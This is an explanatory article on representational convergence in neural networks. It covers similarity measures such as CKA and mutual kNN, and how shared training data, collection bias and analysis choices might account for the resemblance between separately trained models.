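# Do neural networks really converge on the same representations? Shared training data and analysis choices as alternative explanations

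## What does it mean to say that different networks converge?

Representational convergence is the idea that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal descriptions of their inputs, even when their designs, starting points or training data differ. Researchers began studying it seriously in the mid-2010s, at first in networks that classify photographs. The idea became widely known in 2024, when four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that large vision and language models are approaching one common description of the world. Skeptics accept that networks often look alike inside, but some point out that the networks learned from much the same data, and others suspect that part of the resemblance comes from how researchers measure it.

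A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, usually start out random. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples, the training corpus, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier or web pages and books for a language model. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations. The lists for many inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit.

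Suppose that two small networks, A and B, each have a layer of two units, and that a researcher shows both of them the same three photographs. After she subtracts each unit's average over the three photographs, a routine step known as centering, the two activation matrices look like this:

| Photograph | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
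| cat | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| truck | −3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Network B is network A with its units swapped and every activation doubled. Comparing the two column by column misses this, because unit 1 of A separates the animals from the truck, while unit 1 of B separates the dog from the cat. The correlation between these two units is only 0.19.

The order of the units in a layer carries no information. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that reordering a layer's units, and moving their outgoing weights with them, produces an equivalent network. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs from different random weights to put the "animal" unit in the same place. Often the two layers also differ in size, with 768 units in one and 4,096 in the other, for example, so their units can't all be paired one to one.

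### Measuring similarity without matching units

Researchers usually get around this problem by comparing inputs with each other within each network, then comparing the two sets of results. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). In the example, the dog and the cat are 2.2 apart in A and 4.5 apart in B, the cat and the truck are 4.1 and 8.2 apart, and the dog and the truck are 5.1 and 10.2 apart. Each distance in B is about twice the distance in A, so the pattern is the same.

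In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore reordering of the units, rotation (which mixes the units but keeps every distance between inputs) and a uniform change of scale, but not every invertible linear transformation. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally carry any arrangement of those inputs onto any other, so a measure that ignored all such maps would no longer distinguish one layer from another.

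Their own proposal, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), has become a standard choice. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centered activation matrices of the two networks for the same inputs. The product $XX^\top$ is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs, the dot product of their representations, which is large when the two point the same way. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\;\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

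The angle brackets stand for multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. For the three photographs, every entry in B is four times the matching entry in A. The dog–truck entry, for example, is −6 in A and −24 in B. The division cancels this factor of four, so CKA is exactly 1.

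Kornblith and colleagues also gave a practical argument for it. They trained ten image networks of identical design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that, unlike CKA, ignores every invertible linear transformation, did so between 1.4% and 10.6% of the time, depending on how they summarized its output.

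Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual kNN) uses much less of the table. For each input $i$ out of $n$, take the $k$ inputs closest to it in network A, and call that set $N_k^A(i)$; do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, in both networks the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat, the cat's is the dog and the truck's is the cat, so the score is again 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected score for two unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, which is one half for three photographs and $k=1$, and just under 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and $k=10$. The measure is attractive because it ignores distances between unrelated things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues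 (2024) preferred it to CKA partly because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the pairwise distances between inputs in one network with those in the other. The correlation is commonly by rank, as in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), and the score runs from −1 to 1.

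These measures can disagree about the same pair of networks. If we multiply the activations of B's first unit by four and change nothing else, the dog is closer to the truck than to the cat in B. CKA falls to 0.55, mutual kNN falls to one third, which is below chance for three inputs, and RSA falls to −0.5. Three photographs are far too few for serious use, but the disagreement does not depend on the small number. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change which stretches distances unevenly but keeps their order leaves every neighbour set the same and can still lower CKA. The paper ranks such criteria by strictness and argues that several recent studies reached opposite conclusions about the same models because they applied criteria of different strictness. Consistent with this, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that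 the growth of agreement with model size weakens as the requirement that distances match becomes stricter. A claim that two networks have converged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the inputs.

### What proponents claim

One claim is that separately trained networks learn the same features, which Li and colleagues called "convergent learning". They trained four copies of an image classifier on the same photographs from different random weights. The four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but that didn't show whether they worked the same way internally. Li and colleagues found that a core of features recurred across networks, while others appeared in only one. Kornblith and colleagues extended the comparison to networks trained on two different photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the early layers were similar but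 the later ones were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the similarity came at least partly from learning. Huh and colleagues make a stronger claim. They describe "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models, as a common dictionary that all the models discovered independently, though a skeptic will question whether the discoveries were independent.

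Huh and colleagues make a larger claim, that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This is a claim about where networks are heading, whereas convergent learning was only about how similar they are now. They give three reasons to expect this convergence: each additional task rules out some representations that would have worked for fewer tasks, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events, in which pictures and words each record events one-to-one. A network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random will, under mild conditions, end up with dot products equal (up to a constant) to $\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$, which measures how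 much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. One-to-one records preserve those frequencies, so a network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the words learn the same similarities. They concede that the argument holds strictly only when each kind of data captures everything, which real captions and photographs do not. Their main empirical support is that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

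The remaining claim is that networks rediscover the stages of processing that engineers used to design by hand. Older language software was built as a pipeline, in which one module labelled parts of speech, another worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones determined who did what to whom or which noun a pronoun stood for. An end-to-end network is a single system trained to go from raw text to final output, and nobody specifies the steps between. According to the claim, the old steps reappear anyway, in roughly the old order, from the lower layers to the upper ones. The best-known case is BERT, a language model from Google, where researchers looked for the stages with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. If networks do reinvent the pipeline, that is some reason to think the stages belong to the problem and not just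 to the engineers' preferences. Similarly, the first layers of many image networks contain detectors for edges at particular angles, much like those in animal visual systems and in older hand-built software. But this claim compares a network with a diagram that people drew beforehand. CKA and mutual kNN don't measure that kind of similarity, so the evidence depends on how good the probes are.

### Two ways to explain the similarity away

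A deflationary explanation accounts for the observed similarity between networks without assuming that they found the same structure independently. There are two kinds of deflationary explanation.

Under the data explanation, the similarity is real but comes from shared training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, observe that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from portions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that the first three also share Wikipedia and collections of books. Stronger models agree more, but this doesn't rule out the data explanation. As Quanta Magazine explains, models that share a training set could grow more alike just by getting better at capturing that set's quirks. A CKA of 0.8 would then be a correct measurement, but people would be wrong to infer from it that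 the networks had converged independently.

How much shared training data weakens the case for the platonic hypothesis depends on what its proponents claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper, points to a modest reading on which models converge only on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Shared data are hardly an objection to that reading, because networks trained on the same web data should learn the same statistics. The objection does apply to the stronger reading, which treats agreement among networks as evidence about the world beyond that data.

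According to the analysis explanation, researchers' choices of layers, inputs and similarity measure inflate the reported similarity, and the real similarity is smaller or absent. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA between unrelated representations rises with layer width. They also show that the common practice of reporting the best score over all pairs of layers favours deep networks, because they have more pairs to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that, in a small test set, two models can have the same nearest neighbour for an input merely because the set contains nothing closer.

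Similarity between networks is genuine convergence only if training produced it, it exceeds what chance yields, and it persists when the data source and the analysis method change. One experiment cannot check all of this. Suppose a researcher feeds the same 1,000 sentences to two language models that both learned from Common Crawl, and obtains a CKA of 0.50 (the figures here are invented). To look for an analysis artifact, she leaves the models as they are and shuffles the pairing, so that sentence 12 in one model is matched with sentence 700 in the other. This removes any real correspondence, but the score falls only to 0.30, so chance alone accounts for that much. The shuffle doesn't test the data explanation, because networks that became similar through shared web pages would pass it as easily as networks that became similar independently. To test that explanation, she trains a new copy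 of the second model on text from a different source and repeats the measurement, keeping everything else the same. The score is now 0.35, and the shuffled baseline is still 0.30.

Both explanations hold in this case. Chance accounts for 0.30 of the original 0.50, and three quarters of the remaining 0.20 disappeared when the models no longer shared a data source. If she had only shuffled, she would have attributed that 0.20 to the models themselves, although most of it came from Common Crawl. Retraining alone would have shown her a drop from 0.50 to 0.35, and she might well have concluded that most of the similarity survives a change of data, when nearly all of that 0.35 is the chance baseline.

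## How could shared training data make networks alike?

Two networks can share training data in three senses. Item overlap means that some of the same examples, such as a particular photograph or web page, appear in both training sets. Source overlap means that the examples come from the same source, even if none of them are the same. For instance, if two networks learn from different halves of the holiday photographs on a photo-sharing site, they never see the same picture, but similar people took the pictures in both halves, for similar reasons and of similar things. Finally, two training sets may have nothing in common except the world they record. Holiday photographs and images from a camera on a barn roof, for example, both show cows with four legs.

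The difference matters because facts about cows reach a network in several steps. People photograph some of the world's cows, in fields or in barns. Researchers copy some of those photographs from the web, discard the ones that fail a filter and perhaps label the rest. The remaining photographs form the corpus, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit it. Two networks with a large item overlap share most of these steps, up to and including the corpus. Networks with only a source overlap share the world and the collection habits but have different corpora. If they share only the world, the steps differ from the moment somebody decides what to record, and whatever the networks still agree about is more likely to reflect cows themselves than photographers' habits.

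### What training sets have in common

Most public text corpora for language models come from the same web archive, Common Crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on preparing a large training corpus, lists C4, RedPajama-V2 and FineWeb among them. RedPajama-V2 contains 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), all from Common Crawl. The GneissWeb corpus itself started from FineWeb, so the two share pages. Other developers add material to Common Crawl, but their additions also tend to be of the same kinds. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Pile, RedPajama and Nemotron-CC combine Common Crawl pages with academic papers, books, code, and medical and legal documents.

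In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) measured how much public text corpora overlap. They pooled seven Arabic corpora and removed near-duplicates, which were documents whose sets of five-character sequences were an estimated 80% or more alike. This cut the pool from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion, or by 40.9%. The Turkish pool shrank by 45.4% and the Hindi pool by 41.5%. Some of the removed text may have been repeated within a single corpus, but about 54 billion of the remaining 178 billion Arabic tokens were in documents that appeared in at least two of the corpora.

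The percentage of text that two corpora share depends on which corpus is being measured. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that 58% of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. A network trained on CulturaX's Tamil text would therefore have seen more than half of the Tamil text in C4, while a network trained on C4's would have seen little of the Tamil text in CulturaX.

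Two corpora can share few documents even when they come from the same source. After Alrashed and Orabona removed near-duplicates from the Arabic pool, 93.8% of the documents in ArabicWeb24 remained, compared with 56.0% for FineWeb-2. Both corpora consist of pages from Common Crawl, although a document-by-document comparison might make them look nearly independent. Alrashed and Orabona suggest that ArabicWeb24's builders kept good pages that other teams' filters usually throw away.

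Some corpora consist largely of text that other corpora lack. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text that shares less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names with the 1,000 biggest websites in FineWeb. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites. Only 5% of its web pages and 9% of its PDF documents have a likely match in the three German corpora that its builders checked.

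Vision datasets draw on a slightly wider range of sources. Liu and He (2024) describe six large image collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, WIT has 11.5 million pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and ImageNet has 14 million pictures found through search engines. Conceptual 12M has 12 million captioned pictures from across the web. But the two largest, LAION with two billion captioned pictures and DataComp with one billion, both come from Common Crawl. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that the builders of both also used CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures to captions, to decide which pictures to keep. CLIP has therefore influenced every network trained on either collection.

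A network can also learn from another network's output. Microsoft, for example, trained its first Phi models partly on textbook-style text that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated. If two developers train on text from the same model, its typical wording and emphasis enter both training sets, even if the sets have no sentences in common. The amount of model-generated text in ordinary web corpora is hard to establish because the people who post it rarely label it.

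Outsiders can't measure most of this overlap for the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues compiled their list of shared sources from developers' own papers, which often name Common Crawl or Wikipedia but don't identify the individual documents. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the training set. Developers often don't disclose which pages passed their filters, in what proportions they mixed their sources, or how much of the text came from other models. When two such models are similar, neither critics nor proponents of convergence can show whether overlap is the reason.

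### Which dataset did this picture come from?

Collection bias is a regularity in data that comes from how people gathered, framed, filtered or labelled the data, rather than from what the data depict. It is often easy to find in text. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news, and its builders excluded pages using blacklists of websites and offensive words. C4's multilingual version contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. Two networks trained on C4 will both learn that patents are a common kind of writing, even though few people read them.

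For images, the best evidence comes from "Name That Dataset", a game Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced in 2011. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could do little better than guess. It did much better, which they attributed to differences in the choice of scenes, photographic style and framing of objects.

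Liu and He repeated the experiment with much larger collections, whose builders had aimed for variety. They trained a network on a million pictures each from YFCC, Conceptual 12M and DataComp, then tested it on new pictures. It identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training pictures without a time limit. To check whether the method would find differences where there were none, Liu and He drew three random sets from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. When the training set was small enough, the network could memorise it, but on new pictures it was right only a third of the time.

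The cases in which the network did badly are more informative about source overlap. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from the six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four, at between 62.8% and 72.1%, are the four that include both DataComp and LAION. A network that recognised the third dataset perfectly and guessed at random between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%, so the real network could barely distinguish these two. Pictures that appeared in both training samples can't have been the reason. Even if LAION contained every picture in DataComp, random samples of a million from each would have only about 500 pictures in common.

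Networks trained on these two datasets also performed similarly in one test. Liu and He trained a network on each dataset without labels and measured its loss, or error, on all the other datasets. On LAION pictures, the network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.801, almost as low as the 1.779 of the network trained on LAION itself. The network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.764. Loss measures performance, so two networks with equal losses can still have different representations, but a large difference in loss shows that the choice of source affected what the networks learned.

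Saleknia and Sabokrou doubt that the dataset classifiers learned much about what the pictures show. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them all to one standard size leaves faint traces. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and fed them to three networks trained to tell YFCC, Conceptual 12M and DataComp apart. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. They also shrank each picture to the standard size, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which left only the damage from resizing. Networks trained on these remainders were 88% to 89% accurate, compared with 84% to 87% when trained on the pictures themselves.

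To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used an existing vision network, DINOv2, to represent each picture, then sorted the representations into three clusters without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the pictures. The two researchers conclude that most of the apparent bias is superficial.

The resizing traces are clearly real, but the 47% probably understates the differences in content. Clustering groups pictures by whatever varies most among them. If it separated cats from cars, the clusters would match the datasets poorly even if one dataset had twice as many cats as the other. To avoid the resizing problem, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used a captioning model to describe each picture in a single sentence. A classifier given only these sentences still identified the dataset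 63.8% of the time. Captions contain no pixels, so traces of resizing can hardly account for this. Both groups also agree that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and that DataComp has more graphics and product photographs.

These differences matter for convergence only if networks pick them up while learning other things. Liu and He tested this by training a network to fill in missing parts of pictures from the three datasets, again without dataset labels. They then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its activations, which identified the dataset 78.4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset. A classifier could identify which generator had produced a new image 77.6% of the time, not far below the 82.0% they obtained with real pictures. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports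 similar results for web text: networks could identify which corpus a passage came from by its formatting, vocabulary and content, and these fingerprints persisted through training. A developer who trains on another model's output is therefore likely to pass on traces of how that model's training data was collected.

### How frequencies in the data become similar representations

The mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues about contrastive learners, the networks that learn to tell real pairs from random ones, also shows how collection habits could end up in the similarity between networks. Imagine a network that receives pairs such as "cow" and "grass". In half of the pairs, the two things come from the same picture. In the other half, they come from independent random draws. The network has to work out which sort of pair it has received. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of $a$, and $p(a,b)$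 the probability of finding $a$ and $b$ together. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is real are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{random}\mid a,b)}=\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The network scores a pair by the dot product of its two representations, and its training error is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of these odds, which is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$. If real and random pairs are not equally common, the score also includes a constant.

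Apart from this constant, the score depends only on frequencies in the training data, not on the network's starting weights or design, provided that the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest error. Any two such networks trained on data with the same frequencies end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. CKA centers these tables before comparing them, which removes the constant, so the two networks would have a CKA of 1.

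Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10% of the pictures in a collection contain a cow and 30% contain grass. If the two were unrelated, 3% of the pictures would contain both. The pointwise mutual information depends on how often they actually appear together:

| Pictures with a cow and grass | $p(a,b)/(p(a)\,p(b))$ | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| 3% | 1 | ln 1 = 0 |
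| 1% | 1/3 | ln (1/3) = −1.10 |

Suppose the first row describes a collection of holiday photographs, and a researcher randomly divides it into two sets of a million pictures and trains a network on each. The sets have no pictures in common, but chance differences between them would typically change the logarithm by only a few thousandths. Both networks therefore arrive at about 1.10 for cows and grass, because both sets reflect how people photographed cows.

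Photographers can create positive pointwise mutual information between cows and grass even if the two are unrelated in the world. Suppose that of 1,000 scenes, 100 contain a cow, 300 contain grass and 30 contain both, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 0. Photographers skip 63 of the 70 scenes that have a cow but no grass, because barns are dark and unattractive, and they record every other scene. That leaves 937 photographs, of which 37 contain a cow, 300 contain grass and 30 contain both. The pointwise mutual information is now $\ln\frac{30\times 937}{37\times 300}=0.93$.

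This is a problem for Huh and colleagues' inference from the data to the world, which requires a record of every event. Even if every photograph recorded its scene perfectly, the frequencies would still be wrong, because most cows indoors are never photographed. More data wouldn't fix this by itself. Huh and colleagues expect networks to capture the statistics of reality better as training sets grow, and a larger training set does reduce random error. But if it comes from the same photographers, it will also record their preferences more precisely.

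The derivation assumes contrastive learners that reach the lowest possible error. Real networks don't reach it, and language models that predict the next word aren't contrastive learners, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive networks also learn which things occur together. The derivation therefore shows that shared data-collection habits can make networks alike, but not how much of the observed similarity they cause. Experiments that vary the overlap in training data are better evidence of that.

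### Are shared data a rival explanation?

Proponents of convergence can accept all of this and still deny that it is an objection. Networks learn about the world only through data, so if two networks learn the same fact about it, both of their datasets must have contained evidence of that fact and been alike in at least that way. On this view, shared data explain the networks' agreement only in the sense that looking at Saturn explains why two astronomers agree about it.

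This reply works for regularities that hold however people collect the data. Cows have four legs in holiday photographs, barn footage and veterinary textbooks, so networks can learn this from any of these sources. Colour may be a less trivial example. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur near each other in the photographs of CIFAR-10 and built a representation of colours from the counts. They compared it with representations from language models, which had learned about colours only from text. Both roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours in human perception. Photographers and writers record colours in very different ways, so a shared collection habit is unlikely to explain the similarity, although human eyesight may have influenced both.

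The reply fails for cows and grass because the two networks' agreement reflects a fact about holiday photographs. Both networks learned from such photographs, and both have a value of 1.10. A network that learned from the barn camera might have a value of −1.10, and all three values would be correct for the data each network learned from. The astronomers' agreement would be worth just as little if their telescopes had the same lens flaw and they were describing the flaw.

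The reply is therefore right about some regularities but not others, and a high similarity score between two networks doesn't show which kind produced it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reaches a similar conclusion using an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog also occurs whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and correlation alone can't show whether the state represents the dog or the light. Similarly, an activation that rises for cows in both of the holiday-photograph networks may rise just as reliably for meadows. Measures such as CKA compare patterns of correlation, so they can't show whether the activation represents cows or meadows.

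Agreement between networks is weaker evidence when their training data partly overlap, because the networks are not independent sources. Alrashed and Orabona also rely on agreement in their method for building a corpus. They treat each team's decision to keep a document as a vote for its quality, and retain the documents that at least two corpora contain. A model trained on the resulting Arabic corpus scored 0.161 on their tests, against 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus, so the votes do carry some information. But the votes are not independent. CulturaX merges the multilingual version of C4 with another corpus, so an Arabic page that appears in both C4 and CulturaX may reflect one team's decision counted twice. Similarly, agreement among ten networks that all learned from Common Crawl is some evidence about the world, but much less than ten independent observers would provide.

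Some collection habits may be impossible to vary. Replacing holiday photographs with barn footage changes the photographer, but a person still decided that the barn was worth filming. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share a robust structure, but point out that all the data come from humans living on Earth. They therefore reject the inference that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. *Reality and Practice* goes further and reinterprets what networks converge on. It argues that the mathematics of Huh and colleagues leads only to a statistic of whatever process generates the data, and that this process is human practice, which changes over time. If so, networks might converge as strongly as Huh and colleagues expect, but the representation they converge on would shift as people began to photograph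 and write about different things.

These two objections count against the platonic interpretation more than against convergence itself. A regularity that appears in holiday photographs, barn footage and satellite images may still depend on human interests, but the habits of Flickr users can't explain it. If networks trained separately on each of those sources still represented it in the same way, that would be meaningful convergence, whether or not it supported the platonic interpretation.

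## What happens to similarity when the shared data are varied?

Researchers who train their own networks can control how much data those networks share, which they can't do with finished commercial models. If shared data explain the similarity, two networks should become less alike as researchers remove shared examples, and even less alike when their data come from different sources. Several groups have tried removing shared examples. There is less evidence on changing the source, although it matters more for the claim that networks find the same structure independently.

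### Removing shared examples

Li and colleagues at Duke University ran the most direct experiment on how shared data affect similarity. They split a dataset into two training sets with a chosen item overlap, from 0 (no shared examples) to 1 (identical sets), then trained a network on each and measured how similar the two networks were. For images they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. For text they used nanoGPT, a small open-source language model in the style of OpenAI's GPT series. They repeated the image experiments with 10 random seeds and the text experiments with six, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single set of starting weights.

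Similarity generally rose with item overlap, but there were exceptions. A later version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, adds large language models and image generators. It reports more cautiously that overlap is "positively associated" with similarity in many of the settings. The evidence is clear for networks that classify pictures or text and weaker for models that generate language.

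The weaker result is more relevant to commercial language models, whose training on shared web pages prompted the study, but it is hard to interpret. Sharing documents may have little effect on similarity. Or two samples of the same kind of text may be so alike that replacing one with the other changes little, in which case the shared source could still account for most of the similarity.

Li and colleagues also tested whether networks become alike because they perform the same task, which is one of the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence. Changing the task usually means changing the pictures too, since a network that classifies dogs needs pictures of dogs. Li and colleagues therefore kept the pictures fixed and changed only the labels. For instance, a picture of a red bus can be labeled "bus" for one network and "red" for another. Networks with more similar tasks also tended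 to have more similar representations. This supports the idea that tasks constrain representations, but because people choose the labels, the similarity could also come from a shared human decision about what to distinguish.

Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing the overlap narrows down the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together, so task overlap was the better predictor. These figures show that overlap affects similarity, but they don't measure how much of the similarity would disappear without it. For example, if CKA rose with perfect regularity from 0.80 to only 0.82 as data overlap went from 0 to 1, the mutual information would be high, even though nearly all of the similarity would remain with no shared examples.

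### Two halves of one source

Even when the two networks in this design share no training items, they learn from parts of the same dataset, so any remaining similarity could still come from the way that dataset was collected. Li and colleagues came closest to varying source overlap with the text models, where they varied the task by changing which corpora the models shared. But corpora usually differ in subject and style as well as in how people collected them, so the effect of the source is hard to isolate.

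Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found an exact solution for a simple case in which networks learn from separate training sets. Each training example has $d$ random input numbers and one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The true weights are the same for every example and represent the structure of the data source. Two simple linear networks each learn from their own set of $n$ examples. Under Umar and Laio's assumptions, each network's hidden layer comes to encode a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the similarity between the networks depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the weights they learned.

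When $n$ is larger than $d$, each learned weight is the true weight plus an error caused by the noise in that network's examples. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance of the true weights, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the variance of the noise and $\alpha=n/d$ the number of examples per input number. For large $n$ and $d$, the average variance of the errors is $\sigma_\epsilon^2/(\alpha-1)$. The two networks have no examples in common, so their errors are independent and only the true weights contribute to the correlation:

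$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\dfrac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\alpha-1}}=\frac{S}{S+\dfrac{1}{\alpha-1}},\qquad S=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}.$$

$S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A few values show how quickly the correlation rises:

| Examples per input number ($\alpha$) | $\rho$ when $S=1$ | $\rho$ when $S=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
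| 11 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Networks with no shared examples thus become nearly identical once they have enough data. If they had learned from the same examples, they would have made the same errors, and $\rho$ would be 1 with any amount of data. Sharing examples can therefore add at most $1-\rho$, which for $S=5$ is 0.17 at two examples per input number and 0.02 at eleven. If something similar holds for networks trained on web data, sharing individual pages should matter mainly for things that rarely appear in the corpus.

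The formula doesn't depend on where the true weights come from. Suppose, going a step beyond Umar and Laio, that each source adds its own collection bias to the weights that describe the world, and that these biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Two networks trained on separate halves of one source both learn its bias, so $\rho$ still approaches 1 as the data grow. If the networks are trained on different sources with unrelated biases, $\rho$ approaches only $\sigma_w^2/(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2)$, which is two thirds if the biases have half the variance of the world's weights. Reducing item overlap within one source can't reveal this gap, because both networks still learn the same bias.

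Umar and Laio also trained pairs of identical image classifiers on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, giving each network between 100 images and half of the training set. They replaced some labels with random ones and measured how well closeness between images in one network predicted closeness in the other. Agreement fell as the labels became noisier. It also dipped near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a network has just enough adjustable weights to fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. The number of examples and the quality of the labels can therefore change similarity even when the networks share no training images, so an overlap experiment has to hold both fixed. Both networks in each pair started from the same random weights, which may have made them more alike than separately initialized networks would be.

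Kornblith and colleagues found similar representations in the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100. The two collections have different categories, but their builders took the pictures for both from the same larger set, 80 Million Tiny Images, which came from web searches. The similarity therefore survived a change of categories, but the comparison did not test whether it would survive a change of source.

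### What untrained networks have in common

Networks can also resemble each other because of their design. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this by comparing trained language models with untrained versions that still had random weights. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All were transformers, in which each position in a text repeatedly gathers information from other positions. CKA averaged 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between pairs of untrained ones. Mutual kNN with $k=5$ was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones.

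Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed convergence comes from architecture, and that training makes models less similar. The untrained models' score is far above what mismatched inputs would give by chance. With 800 inputs and $k=5$, unrelated representations would share about 0.6% of their neighbours, but the untrained models shared 59%. This is probably because they all received the same 800 texts. A transformer with random weights still preserves some information about its input, such as its length or which words recur, and another may preserve the same information similarly.

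This is a serious problem for anyone who presents a CKA of 0.6 as evidence of learning without measuring untrained models. The trained models' similarity could still be learned, though. Usama and Chang describe it as a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics, but training could have erased the architectural similarity and produced a different, learned similarity of 0.612. The two averages are consistent with either explanation. Comparing each trained model with untrained ones would help, because a trained model that kept much of its original structure should still resemble them. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison for image networks and found a weak resemblance.

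High CKA scores may also be misleading, because CKA can be high merely when a few directions account for most of the variation in each network's activations and those directions happen to match. For example, if untrained transformers separated the 800 texts mainly by length, their CKA could be high even if their representations were otherwise dissimilar. Mutual kNN doesn't rule this out, because a direction that dominates the distances between texts also determines many of their nearest neighbours.

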